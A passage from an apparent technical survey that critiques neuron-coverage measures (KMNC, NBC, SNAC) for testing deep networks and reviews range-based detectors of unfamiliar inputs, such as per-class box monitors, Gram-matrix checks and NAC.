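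The paper has other inconsistencies. It gives the source of the near-copies as 100 texts in one place and as 10% of the original 5,000, which is 500, in another. For one-class sets of 2,500 texts, it reports a KMNC for BERT of 75.1% at k = 50 and 77.5% at k = 100. That is impossible if the texts and ranges were the same, because cutting each section in half can't raise KMNC. BERT's one-class SNAC also rose only from 41.1% to 42.4% when the set doubled from 2,500 to 5,000 texts, much less than the formula would suggest.

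The paper's counts of successes also differ. For the near-copies, the abstract reports 26 of 33 and the text reports 44 of 56. The tables explain most of this difference, because they show 26 of 33 for the classification tasks and 44 of 55 when the writing tasks are included. For KMNC, NBC and SNAC alone, the expected order held in 24 of 25 cases, and in the experiment on classes it held in all 15 cases. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable for these models, even if some individual scores are wrong.

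Repetitive test sets can still score high. In Yuan and colleagues' image experiments, noisy copies of 100 photographs mostly scored higher than the real test images, because the noise pushed neurons to new values. For a network that judges film reviews, they made the copies by shuffling the words of 100 reviews. These copies had lower SNAC than the real test set (0.03% against 0.11%), but they raised KMNC more over the training data (2.99 percentage points against 1.92). So how the copies differ from their originals can matter more than how many originals there are, and a repetitive test set can fall in any cell of the four-way table.

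That network's scores also show that a very low SNAC can be misleading. Yuan and colleagues used 17,500 reviews for training and 17,500 for testing, so the no-shift formula gives a SNAC of 50%, but they measured 0.11% on ordinary test data. Whatever the cause, this gap can't mean that the test reviews were hundreds of times closer to the training reviews than new reviews from the same source would be.

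### Unusual values inside the range

A neuron's activations can leave a gap in the middle of its range. Suppose a neuron outputs between 0 and 1 for most training images and between 8 and 9 for the rest. An output of 4.5 on a test image is far from every training output, but NBC and SNAC do not count it because it is well within the range of 0 to 9. Yuan and colleagues make this objection using a plot of two neurons, in which a few outliers lie far from the main clusters but within the range of both neurons.

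KMNC does register the value, but it counts a section in the gap like any other, so test inputs that land there raise the score. With k = 900, each section of this neuron's range is 0.01 wide, and the training data can reach at most 200 of them, or 22%. A test set spread evenly from 0 to 9 could reach nearly all 900. A tester who took a high KMNC as a sign that the test data resemble the training data would prefer this test set to one that did, although most of its activations never occurred in training. A KMNC well above the no-shift baseline should therefore raise suspicion of shift, as should one well below it.

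### Changes in how neurons combine

All three measures can stay at their baselines even when the relationship between neurons has reversed. Suppose that two neurons rise and fall together on the training data, so that when one outputs 1, 2, 3 or 4, the other outputs the same. On the test data, they move in opposite directions:

| Input | Training: neuron A | Training: neuron B | Test: neuron A | Test: neuron B |
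| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2nd | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3rd | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4th | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each neuron individually outputs exactly the same values in both sets. So no test activation is out of range, and the test set reaches every section that the training set reached. But the training data produced none of the four test pairs, and nothing close to the pair (1, 4).

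Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a digit classifier that has two neurons in a late layer. Plotting one neuron's output against the other's gives a separate cloud of points for each digit. They argue that KMNC, NBC and SNAC should not change if the cloud for the digit 7 is rotated by 90 degrees. This is only approximately true, because rotating a long, thin cloud changes how widely each neuron's outputs spread. The scores stay the same only if the rotated cloud remains within ranges and sections that other digits already fill, which may often be the case when ten digits share two neurons.

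Later layers can sometimes reveal a change in the correlation between neurons. Suppose that neurons A and B each follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9 on the training data and −0.9 on the test data. Neither neuron's own score changes on average. But if a neuron in the next layer computes A − B, its outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.45 on the training data, where A and B nearly cancel, and about 1.95 on the test data. The upper end of its training range would be near 1.9, and about 17% of test inputs would exceed it, so a reasonably large test set would almost certainly contain at least one that does.

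A neuron that computes A + B would instead have test outputs much less spread out than its training outputs, so it would almost never exceed the top of its training range, and its KMNC would fall. Whether range coverage detects a change in how neurons combine therefore depends on the weights in later layers. Measuring only one layer, or only the early ones, removes this indirect chance of detecting the change.

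### One extreme input can dominate the score

A high SNAC can also be misleading, because a single unusual input can pass the upper ends of many neurons at once.

Suppose a LeNet-5 test set contains 10,000 ordinary digits, which together push about 38 of the network's 268 neurons above their training ranges, for a SNAC of 14.3%. A tester then replaces one digit with a corrupted image that pushes 100 neurons above their ranges. About 14 of those were probably covered already, so the number of covered neurons rises to about 124 and SNAC rises to 46%. One image has more than tripled the score, although the other 9,999 still come from the same source as the training data.

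KMNC barely changes, because at k = 1,000 one input can change it by at most 0.1 percentage points. This test set would therefore count as wider than the training data in the four-way table, although it is an ordinary set with one bad file. The high score is useful for finding damaged files, but it is a false alarm if the tester wants to know whether the data as a whole have shifted.

Splitting the test set can show whether a high value comes from one corrupted image or from a shift in the whole set. The tester divides the 10,000 images at random into ten groups of 1,000 and computes SNAC for each. The no-shift baseline is 1.6%. With one corrupted image, the group that contains it scores about 38% and the other nine stay near 1.6%. If the whole test set were displaced by one standard deviation, as in the earlier example, each group would score around 50%. Each image needs to go through the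 network only once.

Splitting the test set into groups can't always distinguish a few corrupted inputs from a shift in the whole set. If one image in a hundred is corrupted, each of ten groups of 1,000 will contain about ten corrupted images, and every group will score high even though 99% of the data are ordinary. The groups would also score high if the whole test set were displaced or wider than the training data. To tell these cases apart, the tester would have to count how many inputs exceed the upper end of each neuron's training range, which NBC and SNAC don't record.

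## How the measures respond to altered and unfamiliar inputs

A high score could mean that the test inputs are unusual for the network, or that the network gets them wrong. These often go together, but a network can classify a cartoon cat correctly and misclassify an ordinary photograph. None of the three measures uses the correct answers, so coverage can only be linked to errors indirectly, for example if unusual inputs are harder to classify. Many published experiments don't separate unusual inputs from errors, because they add inputs that cause errors to an ordinary test set and check whether coverage rises.

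### Adding altered images to a clean test set

Ma and colleagues ran this experiment when they introduced the measures in 2018. They scored the ordinary test images on each of their five networks, then scored them again together with a copy of each image, altered slightly to make the network err. They did this with four published ways of altering images (FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW), though they couldn't get JSMA to run on the two large networks. Each combined set had 20,000 digits or 10,000 photographs. The table shows SNAC in percent. Its last column gives the SNAC expected if the added images had been new, unaltered ones from the same source.

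| Network | Clean | + FGSM | + BIM | + JSMA | + CW | + fresh images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-1 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 40.4 | 46 |
| LeNet-4 | 13.5 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 24 |
| LeNet-5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 20.2 | 23.5 | 14.9 | 26 |
| VGG-19 | 4.6 | 10.5 | 9.8 | – | 4.7 | at most 9.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 13.1 | – | 5.4 | at most 9.4 |

The last column follows from the no-shift formula, which predicts a rise from 14.3% to 25% when the digit test set doubles. Starting from the measured scores gives slightly different numbers. If no clean test image passed a neuron's upper end, that neuron's highest activation over the 70,000 images came from a training image. The chance that 10,000 new digits contain a higher one is 10,000 / 80,000, so they should pass the upper end of one in eight of the remaining neurons. For the photographs, the size of the profiling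 set is uncertain, but adding 5,000 new images can at most double the expected score, because they would pass as many ends on average as the first 5,000, and some of those would be the same ends.

In 11 of the 12 digit results, the altered images raised SNAC by no more than fresh digits would have. The exception is JSMA on LeNet-4, where 41 of the 148 neurons exceeded the upper ends of their ranges, compared with a calculated 36 for fresh digits. Chance could easily produce that gap. Ma and colleagues took the rises to mean that the altered images reach new internal states of the network, but another 10,000 ordinary digits should have reached about as many new states or more.

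This doesn't show that the altered digits are ordinary. They are near-copies of images already in the set, and exact copies would have added no coverage, so even a rise of five points may mean that the alterations raised some activations. Testing this would require a control group of copies with harmless changes of about the same size, which Ma and colleagues didn't include.

SNAC scores the altered photographs higher than an equal number of clean ones. On ResNet-50, the clean photographs cover 4.7% of neurons and the clean and BIM photographs together cover 13.1%, so the BIM photographs alone must cover at least 8.4%, about 1.8 times the clean score. On VGG-19, the same subtraction gives at least 5.9% for FGSM and 5.2% for BIM, compared with 4.6% for the clean photographs. A few extreme images could account for these gaps, because SNAC doesn't record how many inputs exceeded the top of each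 neuron's training range.

CW images, by contrast, covered no additional neurons in LeNet-4 or LeNet-5 and raised SNAC by only 0.1 points in VGG-19. On their own, they therefore can't score noticeably higher on SNAC than the clean images, even though they are designed to fool the network. Ma and colleagues suggest that CW's smaller changes disturb the network's internal activations less.

Part of the signal in the large networks comes from the lower ends of the activation ranges. Twice NBC minus SNAC gives the share of lower ends passed. In VGG-19, this share was 1.0% for the clean photographs and 6.9% for the clean and FGSM photographs together, a sevenfold rise, while the share of upper ends passed rose a little more than twofold. Some VGG-19 neurons evidently responded to every training image but responded less to the altered ones, so NBC can add information to SNAC even in a ReLU network.

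KMNC rose in every case, but probably because the test set was larger. At k = 10,000, the altered digits raised it by between 8.8 and 14.2 points. If activations were bell-shaped, doubling the test set with new, unaltered digits would raise it by about 9 points, from 41% to 50%. The rises hardly depended on how the images were altered. On ResNet-50, for example, KMNC rose from 22.8% to 29.3% for FGSM, 29.6% for BIM and 29.4% for CW, although SNAC ranged from 5.4% to 13.1% for the same three sets.

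Under KMNC, a near-copy of an image counts as almost new because the sections are so narrow. In a neuron with bell-shaped activations, each of 10,000 sections is less than a thousandth of a standard deviation wide, so nearly any change to the image, harmful or not, moves the activation into a different section. KMNC at a high k is therefore a poor way to tell altered images from slightly different ordinary ones.

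Ma and colleagues concluded that raising coverage could help find faults to some extent, but they said the usual caveat about code coverage applied to their measures too.

### Harmless and harmful changes to text

Ren and colleagues (2026) included the missing control group in their experiments on language models. They started with 5,000 texts that the model had classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. They made a noise set by changing letters or words in each text without changing the model's answer, for example by turning "How" into "Htow". They made an error set of the same size with changes that did alter the model's answer. They then added each set in turn to the original texts and measured how much coverage rose.

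The table gives the rises in percentage points for three kinds of transformer. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a text all at once, decoder-only models such as Llama-2 produce text one token at a time, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two. KMNC uses k = 100.

| Model type | SNAC, noise | SNAC, errors | NBC, noise | NBC, errors | KMNC, noise | KMNC, errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
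| Decoder-only | 21.8 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Encoder-only | 19.4 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Encoder-decoder | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

NBC and SNAC rise by about 20 points whether or not the model gets the added texts wrong. Averaged over the six NBC and SNAC comparisons, the error texts add about 0.3 points more than the noise texts. Over all the measures in the study, the paper reports this difference as 0.28 points in one place and 0.32 in another, and its table implies about 0.23. The discrepancy hardly matters because all three figures are tiny compared with the 20-point rise.

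The difference may still be real. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples and ran a significance test for each model type. For SNAC the p-values were 0.019, 0.003 and 0.021, so a gap this consistent would be unlikely if errors had no effect. But a gap of less than one point doesn't help a tester who has only one score and doesn't know how many of the texts are wrong.

Test size explains most of the 20 points. Ren and colleagues don't say whether they recorded the ranges on 1,000 or 5,000 texts. With 5,000, the no-shift formula predicts that SNAC rises from 50% to 66.7% when the test set doubles to 10,000. With 1,000, it predicts a rise from 83% to 91%. The measured scores on the classification tasks fit the larger profiling set:

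| Model | Original texts | With error texts added (three methods) | Formula, 5,000 profiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 45.1 | 62.0 to 68.0 | 50 → 66.7 |
| BERT | 49.9 | 65.9 to 70.4 | 50 → 66.7 |
| T5 | 49.8 | 66.7 to 70.2 | 50 → 66.7 |

A set that is half error texts scores almost the same as a set of 10,000 ordinary texts. The added texts are altered copies, so the set would score lower than the formula predicts if the alterations had no effect. The alterations seem to have changed each text's activations enough for the copy to count as roughly one new text. A misspelling can do this because it splits a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, whose activations strongly affect the average that Ren and colleagues take over a short text.

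The error texts raised SNAC by 13 to 16 points on translation and summarising, less than the formula predicts for fresh texts. Here too, the scores provide no evidence of shift beyond the effect of a larger test set.

Profiling on such a small sample also leaves less room for a shift to raise the score. If Ren and colleagues had recorded the ranges on several hundred thousand training texts, the baseline would have been around 1%, and a real difference between noise and clean texts might have been clear. Their result is strong evidence that SNAC and NBC don't separate errors from noise in this setting, but weaker evidence about whether they can separate altered texts from clean ones.

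### Invalid test images

An image can also be unusual because it no longer shows the kind of object the network is meant to recognise. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three tools that generate test images: DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. Many of the generated digit images were no longer recognisable as digits. Dola and colleagues called such images invalid and asked whether coverage could be used to distinguish them from valid ones.

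To sort the images, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images. It assigns a high probability to images like those and a low probability to others. They chose the probability cut-off that best separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing, and house-number photographs from CIFAR-10 photographs. The two types of error had rates of 0.3% and 1.4% for the digits, and 2.4% and 6.2% for the house numbers. By this test, 42% of the generated images were invalid on average, including every image from DeepConcolic.

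Dola and colleagues then measured plain neuron coverage, KMNC (with k = 100), NBC and SNAC separately for the valid and invalid images, on four digit networks and four house-number networks. Invalid images scored at least as high as valid ones 72% of the time. They conclude that the measures can't distinguish the two groups and that invalid images can inflate coverage.

The 72% figure overstates how often invalid images score higher. A third of the 96 comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid images, so the invalid ones were counted as scoring higher by default. Limiting the comparisons to the three range measures and the other two tools leaves 48. Invalid images scored higher in 25 of these, valid images scored higher in 18, and five were ties at zero. This nearly even split still supports the conclusion that a high score doesn't identify invalid images.

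Group size complicates this further. Dola and colleagues didn't match the number of valid and invalid images, so their KMNC scores may reflect little more than how many images were in each group. For DLFuzz, most images were valid and KMNC was higher for the valid images in all eight networks. The clearest case is the largest digit network, where valid images had a KMNC of 47.5% and invalid ones 1.6%. Fewer than 1% of the images there were invalid, and at k = 100 a KMNC of 1.6% could come from as few as two images. For DeepXplore, KMNC was higher for the invalid images in all eight networks. Its valid images reached only 7.1% on LeNet-4, which could come from as few as eight images.

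SNAC is more informative here because so few images should exceed the upper end of a neuron's training range by chance. DeepXplore started from 500 images and altered them by changing the lighting, covering part of the image or blacking out small patches. If each original image gave at most one test image per alteration, there were at most 1,500 test images, and SNAC without a shift would be at most 2.4% for the digits and 2.0% for the house numbers.

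The invalid images scored well above this in four of the eight networks, with 6.8% on LeNet-4, 6.7% on LeNet-5, and 9.1% and 5.5% on two of the house-number networks. In the other four they scored between 1.2% and 2.4%, which ordinary images could match. So SNAC flagged some of the invalid images as unusual, but its success depended on the network.

An autoencoder rejected between 36% and 46% of the images DLFuzz generated for the three LeNets as unlike any digit in the training data. NBC and SNAC failed to detect these invalid images in LeNet-1 and LeNet-4, where both measures were exactly 0 because none of the images pushed any neuron's activation outside its training range.

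The sorting depends on the autoencoder. Dola and colleagues note that autoencoders sometimes give higher probabilities to images from another dataset than to those they were trained on. For example, one trained on CIFAR-10 can do this with images of house numbers. They chose their two datasets to avoid this problem, so their method might work less well on other kinds of images.

### Which images fill new sections

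The DLFuzz result shows that unfamiliar images can stay inside every range. A separate question is whether images that raise KMNC tend to be unfamiliar. Ma, who co-invented the range measures, had already raised this issue for testing in general with Berend, Xie and colleagues in *Cats are not fish* (2020). They ran 451 experiments on 42 networks with 1.2 million test inputs, and argued that testing tools find thousands of errors without showing whether these come from a fault in the network or from inputs the network was never meant to handle.

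Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, studied KMNC using a search program that made common changes to training images, such as moving or recolouring them. The program kept correctly classified images if they raised KMNC, and it also collected the images that the network misclassified. Berend then repeated the search with a filter that scored how unlike the training data each image was and rejected any that scored above the 99th percentile of the training images' scores.

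| Dataset | Images collected | Without filter | With filter | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Classified correctly | 59,255 | 58,932 | 0.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classified wrongly | 3,656 | 3,299 | 9.76% |
| Digits | Classified correctly | 16,370 | 16,413 | −0.26% |
| Digits | Classified wrongly | 2,395 | 2,210 | 7.72% |

The filter removed hardly any of the correctly classified images that raised KMNC. It is set to reject 1% of the training images, so a reduction of 0.55% is no more than ordinary images would produce. (The negative reduction for the digits means that the filtered search happened to collect a few more images.) Reaching a new section is therefore very weak evidence that a single image is unfamiliar. This fits the no-shift baseline, which leaves many sections empty for any ordinary test set to fill.

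Searches guided by plain neuron coverage gave a very different result, with the filter removing 62% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and 55% of the misclassified ones. Berend attributes the difference to KMNC's finer divisions. A likely reason is that ordinary images soon activate nearly every neuron they can, so only a strange image adds to plain coverage, while KMNC always has more sections for ordinary images to reach. The searches also used different testing tools, which may explain some of the difference.

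The misclassified images were more often unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity and error are related. In the KMNC search, the filter rejected 8% to 10% of them. It accepted the other 90% or more as familiar, so a method that detected every unfamiliar image would still have missed most of these errors.

Berend also retrained the networks on 10,000 of the errors and tested them on 2,000 others. Networks retrained on familiar-looking errors were 10.05% more accurate than those retrained on errors chosen at random. Networks retrained only on unfamiliar ones lost 54.62% in accuracy on average. In the larger 2020 study, retraining that took the distribution into account also had an advantage of up to 21.5%. Errors on unfamiliar inputs therefore seem to need a different response from errors on ordinary ones, and a developer can't tell from a coverage score which kind a test set contains.

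### Whether coverage goes with errors

Coverage-guided testing is based on the assumption that exercising more of a network's behaviour makes finding errors more likely. In their survey of the field, Guo and colleagues list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. Two results above are evidence against a close link. The CW images caused errors but left SNAC unchanged on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, and the noise texts raised SNAC by about 20 points without causing errors.

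Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on digits or CIFAR-10. They retrained each one three times, each time adding images altered by a different method, which gave 100 networks in all. They scored every network on the original test images and compared its coverage with its robustness to slightly altered inputs. One of their robustness measures was CLEVER, which is higher for more robust networks.

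The comparison of coverage and robustness used Kendall's τ, which checks, for every pair of networks, whether the one with higher coverage is also the more robust. It is +1 if this is always so, −1 if it never is, and near 0 if there is no pattern. On digits, none of KMNC, NBC and SNAC correlated significantly with robustness. On CIFAR-10, SNAC had a weak positive correlation with CLEVER, and KMNC had a negative one. Plain neuron coverage had weak negative correlations with CLEVER on both datasets, between −0.16 and −0.29.

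These weak correlations are unsurprising for SNAC, given the no-shift formula. Before retraining, all networks on the same dataset had the same training and test images, so they have the same baseline apart from the effects of dead neurons and other ties. The retrained networks had larger training sets, which would lower their baselines if Dong and colleagues recorded the ranges on those sets. The other differences in SNAC would come from chance and from details of each network, and there is little reason to expect these to correlate with robustness. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether, for a fixed network, a test set with a higher score is more likely to contain inputs the network gets wrong.

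Dong and colleagues also asked whether retraining on images that raise coverage makes a network more robust. For each network, they measured how much adding altered images to the test set raised coverage, and how much retraining on altured images changed robustness. They found no correlation between the two for any of the three range measures. They point out that fixing a bug revealed by a test improves a faulty program, but retraining produces a network that may differ from the old one in many ways.

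Differences in test set size may also have obscured this comparison. Dong and colleagues kept only the altered images that fooled the network, and success rates ranged from 25% to 94% across methods and families of network. Some test sets therefore grew much more than others, and the rise in coverage partly reflected how many images had succeeded. This would have made it hard to detect a correlation between robustness and the content of the images.

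These results count against using coverage as a target, where developers generate inputs to raise the score and expect a better network. They don't rule out using it as a diagnostic to describe how a test set relates to the training data. *NCCR* (2025) gives a reason to separate the two uses, based on plain neuron coverage. In its experiment with 100 test images from each of ten classes, images of the same class produced very similar outputs in the same neuron, while outputs differed clearly between classes. The natural level of coverage thus depends on which classes a test set contains, and the paper calls blindly trying to increase it unreasonable. This dependence on content could make coverage informative for testers checking for shift.

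Maximising coverage also favours invalid inputs. In the study by Dola and colleagues, adding the invalid images raised total coverage by more than 10% in a quarter of the cases. With DeepXplore's images on LeNet-4, all of the 6.8% SNAC came from invalid images, because none of the valid images pushed a neuron above the upper end of its training range.

One experiment suggests that coverage can help find errors. Ren and colleagues took 1,000 texts and altered them at random to make 10,000 new ones, of which 1,589 changed the model's answer. They then repeated the search, but whenever an altered text raised coverage without causing an error, the program put it back in the queue and altered it further.

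| Guide for the search | Texts that caused errors, out of 10,000 | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Plain neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The 15 extra errors from plain neuron coverage could easily be due to chance, but the gains from NBC and SNAC are too large to be explained that way. On translation and summarising, the guided search with all three measures also lowered the quality of the model's writing more than random changes did, by 10.65% instead of 7.11% on BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference text. The guided search took over two hours of extra computing time on these tasks.

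The gain may come from altering texts repeatedly rather than from coverage itself. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the unguided search altered only the original texts, while the guided search also altered its own earlier results. Texts altered several times are further from the originals and more likely to cause errors, however they were chosen. This would also explain why plain neuron coverage helped so little. The original texts had already activated most of the neurons at lower thresholds, so few altered texts could raise the score and return to the queue. A fairer comparison would return randomly chosen altered texts to the queue as often as the guided search does.

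## Range checks on single inputs

A tester can also use the stored ranges to check one input at a time. The program runs the input through the network, counts the neurons whose activations fall outside their training ranges, and raises an alarm if the count is above a limit. The check can run while the network is in use, and it keeps information that NBC and SNAC discard, such as which image in a batch of a hundred is corrupted. KMNC doesn't work for this because, as Feng and colleagues noted, it gives almost every individual input the same score.

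### How many neurons a clean input drives out of range

The no-shift formula with m = 1 gives a new input from the training distribution a chance of 1 / (n + 1) of passing any given neuron's upper end. Adding this up over all neurons:

expected count = neurons / (n + 1)

| Network | Neurons | Profiling inputs | Expected count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 94,059 | 5,000 | 19 |
| ResNet-50 | 94,059 | 1,400,000 | 0.07 |
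| LeNet-5 | 268 | 60,000 | 0.004 |

If the neurons can also go below their ranges, the expected number of bounds crossed is up to twice as high. A limit of 0 crossings therefore suits LeNet-5 but could be useless for a ResNet-50 profiled on 5,000 photographs.

Correlation between neurons doesn't change the average number of out-of-range neurons per photograph, but it makes the counts very uneven. Across the 5,000 profiling photographs and one new one, each neuron has its highest activation on one photograph, so the 94,059 highs average about 19 per photograph. If neurons were independent, nearly every photograph would have between 8 and 32 highs, but with correlated neurons, a photograph with unusual lighting might have hundreds. If a tenth of the photographs had about 188 highs each and the rest had none, a new photograph would have a 10% chance of driving about 188 neurons out of range.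 A limit of 32 out-of-range neurons would then give a false alarm for one clean photograph in ten, compared with about one in 500 if neurons were independent.

The tester can see this unevenness in the profile by recording which profiling input set each neuron's highest activation, then counting these maxima for each input. Data held out from training are a better guide, though, because the network was fitted to the profiling inputs.

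### Setting the limit

The tester runs the held-out inputs through the network, records the count for each, and sets the limit so that the desired share of counts exceeds it. For a false-alarm rate of 1% with 1,000 held-out inputs, the limit depends on the ten highest counts. The true false-alarm rate could then easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%, so getting a precise rate requires more held-out data.

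Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If a system processes 10,000 images a day and 10 of them are unfamiliar, a 1% false-alarm rate gives about 100 false alarms. If the detector also catches all 10 unfamiliar images, about 10 of every 11 alarms are false.

Measuring the limit also avoids the formula, which published networks often don't follow. The same procedure works if the tester replaces the highs with other thresholds, such as K-SNAC's. If 1% of ordinary inputs exceed each threshold, a clean input would exceed about 940 of ResNet-50's thresholds on average.

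A count of out-of-range neurons misses the same cases as SNAC, including weak activations and values that fall in gaps in the middle of a range. Using narrower ranges can catch some of the inputs that the count misses.

### Separate boxes for each class

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, narrowed the ranges by recording them separately for each class. They build their monitor as follows:

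1. Choose one or more layers near the network's output.
2. For each class, collect the activations of the training inputs that the network classifies correctly.
3. Divide each class's activations into clusters of similar ones. The program keeps adding clusters until another one brings little improvement.
4. For each cluster, record every neuron's lowest and highest activation. Together these ranges form a box.

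When a new input arrives, the network predicts a class, and the monitor checks whether the activations lie inside any of that class's boxes. If they don't, it outputs a warning in place of the prediction. If the monitor covers several layers, the input has to pass the check in every one.

In Henzinger and colleagues' small example, a layer has two neurons. For one class, the first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. For the other class, the ranges are 0.3 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51. Plain range coverage would merge these into 0 to 0.52 and 0.27 to 0.51, so an input with activations of 0.2 and 0.4 would be in range for both neurons. The monitor rejects this input because it doesn't fit either class's ranges.

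The drawback is a higher false-alarm rate, because each box is built from fewer inputs. A clean input passes about 2 × neurons / (inputs in the box + 1) range ends by chance, or fewer if many activations are tied at 0. Henzinger and colleagues' digit network has 40 neurons in its last hidden layer, so up to 1.3% of clean digits would fall outside a single box built from 6,000 training images. With three boxes of 2,000 images each, up to 4% would. Their German traffic sign network has 84 neurons in that layer and about 900 training images per class, which gives up to 18%. They ran into this problem, and for the traffic signs they used fewer clusters and made every box 10% larger.

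To test the monitor, they trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and then showed them images from all the classes. They present the detection and false-alarm rates as bar charts without printed percentages. On the digits, with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such monitors, describes a similar adjustment that moves both ends of every range outwards by a fixed margin.

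Two features of the tests make the results harder to interpret. Henzinger and colleagues count a warning as correct whenever the network's answer is wrong, so a misclassified image from a known class counts as a detection. This could matter a lot on CIFAR-10, where some networks had test accuracy as low as 71%. They also tried extending the boxes to cover the test images of the known classes, which eliminated false alarms and often barely changed detection. But a box always contains the images used to build it, so this result doesn't show how often new images would cause false alarms.

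Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add limits on pairs of neurons. Boxes in four layers detected more than octagons in one layer and gave fewer false warnings. The boxes took 2 seconds to compute, while the octagons took 121.

### Ranges for pairs of channels

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, applied the minimum-maximum check to pairs of channels. For two channels in a layer, the program multiplies their activations at each position of the image and adds up the products. The total is large if both channels respond strongly in the same places. The table of these totals for all pairs, including each channel with itself, is the layer's Gram matrix. The method works like this:

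1. Compute the Gram matrix of every layer for each training image. Then compute nine more versions, raising the activations to the powers 2 to 10 before multiplying and taking the matching root afterwards. Higher powers give more weight to the strongest responses.
2. For each class that the network can predict, record the lowest and highest value of every entry.
3. For a new image, compare each entry with the range for the predicted class. An entry inside the range adds 0. An entry outside it adds its distance from the nearest end, divided by the size of that end.
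4. Add up these deviations within each layer and divide by the layer's average total on held-out images, so that large layers don't dominate.
5. Add the layers together and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a limit.

The check can detect a test input that strongly activates two channels that were never strongly active together in training. Suppose each channel has a single position, and on every training input one channel outputs 4 and the other outputs 1, with each channel being the higher one on some inputs. The highest product in training is then 4. A test input that drives both channels to 4 gives a product of 16, so the entry for this pair adds (16 − 4) / 4 = 3 to the deviation, although each channel is within its own range.

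Checking the range of the products of paired activations would still miss the earlier example, in which two neurons that rose together began to move in opposite directions. The training products there are 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the test products are 4, 6, 6 and 4, all within the training range. Checking pairs therefore helps only if the change produces products outside that range.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 pairs, or about 1.3 million entries over the ten powers. If each class has 5,000 training images, the no-shift formula implies that a clean image falls outside about 525 of these entries' ranges by chance. To save time, Sastry and Oore used the sum of each row of the matrix, which leaves 5,120 values, with about two outside their ranges by chance. Their published results use these row sums, and they report that using them instead of separate entries changed the results by less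 than 0.5%.

The limit is set so that 95% of ordinary test images pass, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images detected at that rate, averaged over two types of network and several sets of unfamiliar images. The comparison method uses only the network's highest class probability and flags an image when that probability is low.

| Network trained on | Gram matrices | Highest class probability |
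| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 19.2% |
| House numbers | 95.2% | 76.7% |

Sastry and Oore say that the method does not perform well on unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-100 images given to a network trained on CIFAR-10.

### Scoring an input by how familiar each activation is

The range checks above treat all values inside a range the same, even those the training data rarely produced. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) replaces the range with a histogram of how often the training data produced each value. Its method, NAC, also accounts for how much each neuron affects the network's decision.

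To measure a neuron's influence, the program first measures how far the network's class probabilities are from a uniform answer that gives every class the same probability. This distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 for a uniform answer and grows as the network becomes more confident. The neuron's influence is the rate at which the distance changes when the neuron's output changes. NAC combines the two numbers:

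state = sigmoid(α × output × influence)

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α controls how sharply it does so.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives a picture a 90% probability of being a cat. A neuron in its last hidden layer outputs 2, and each unit of output raises the cat score by 1 and lowers the dog score by 0.5. To get the neuron's influence, we multiply each of these effects by the gap between that class's probability and 50%, then add the results, which gives 1 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.6. With α = 1, the state is sigmoid(2 × 0.6), or about 0.77. If the network had given the cat only 60% and the neuron had still output 2, the influence would be 0.15 and the state about 0.57. A check on the neuron's output alone would treat the two cases as identical.

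The program then divides the interval from 0 to 1 into M equal sections and records the share of training inputs whose state falls in each. Dividing that share by the section's width gives the density, and the coverage of a state is:

coverage = min(density, r) / r

The tester chooses r, the density that counts as full coverage. With M = 50 and r = 1, a section that holds at least 2% of the training inputs has a coverage of 1, one that holds 0.5% has 0.25, and an empty one has 0. An input's score is the average coverage over the neurons in each layer, summed over layers. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar.

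Unlike KMNC, NAC scores a single input by how well the training data filled the section of the activation range where the input lands, so an input in the gap between two clusters of training values gets a low score.

On ImageNet, using one layer, Liu and colleagues detected 83% of unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals with NAC at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 64% when they left out influence and used the neurons' outputs alone. They built the profiles from only 1,000 training images for the ResNets and 50,000 for a vision transformer.

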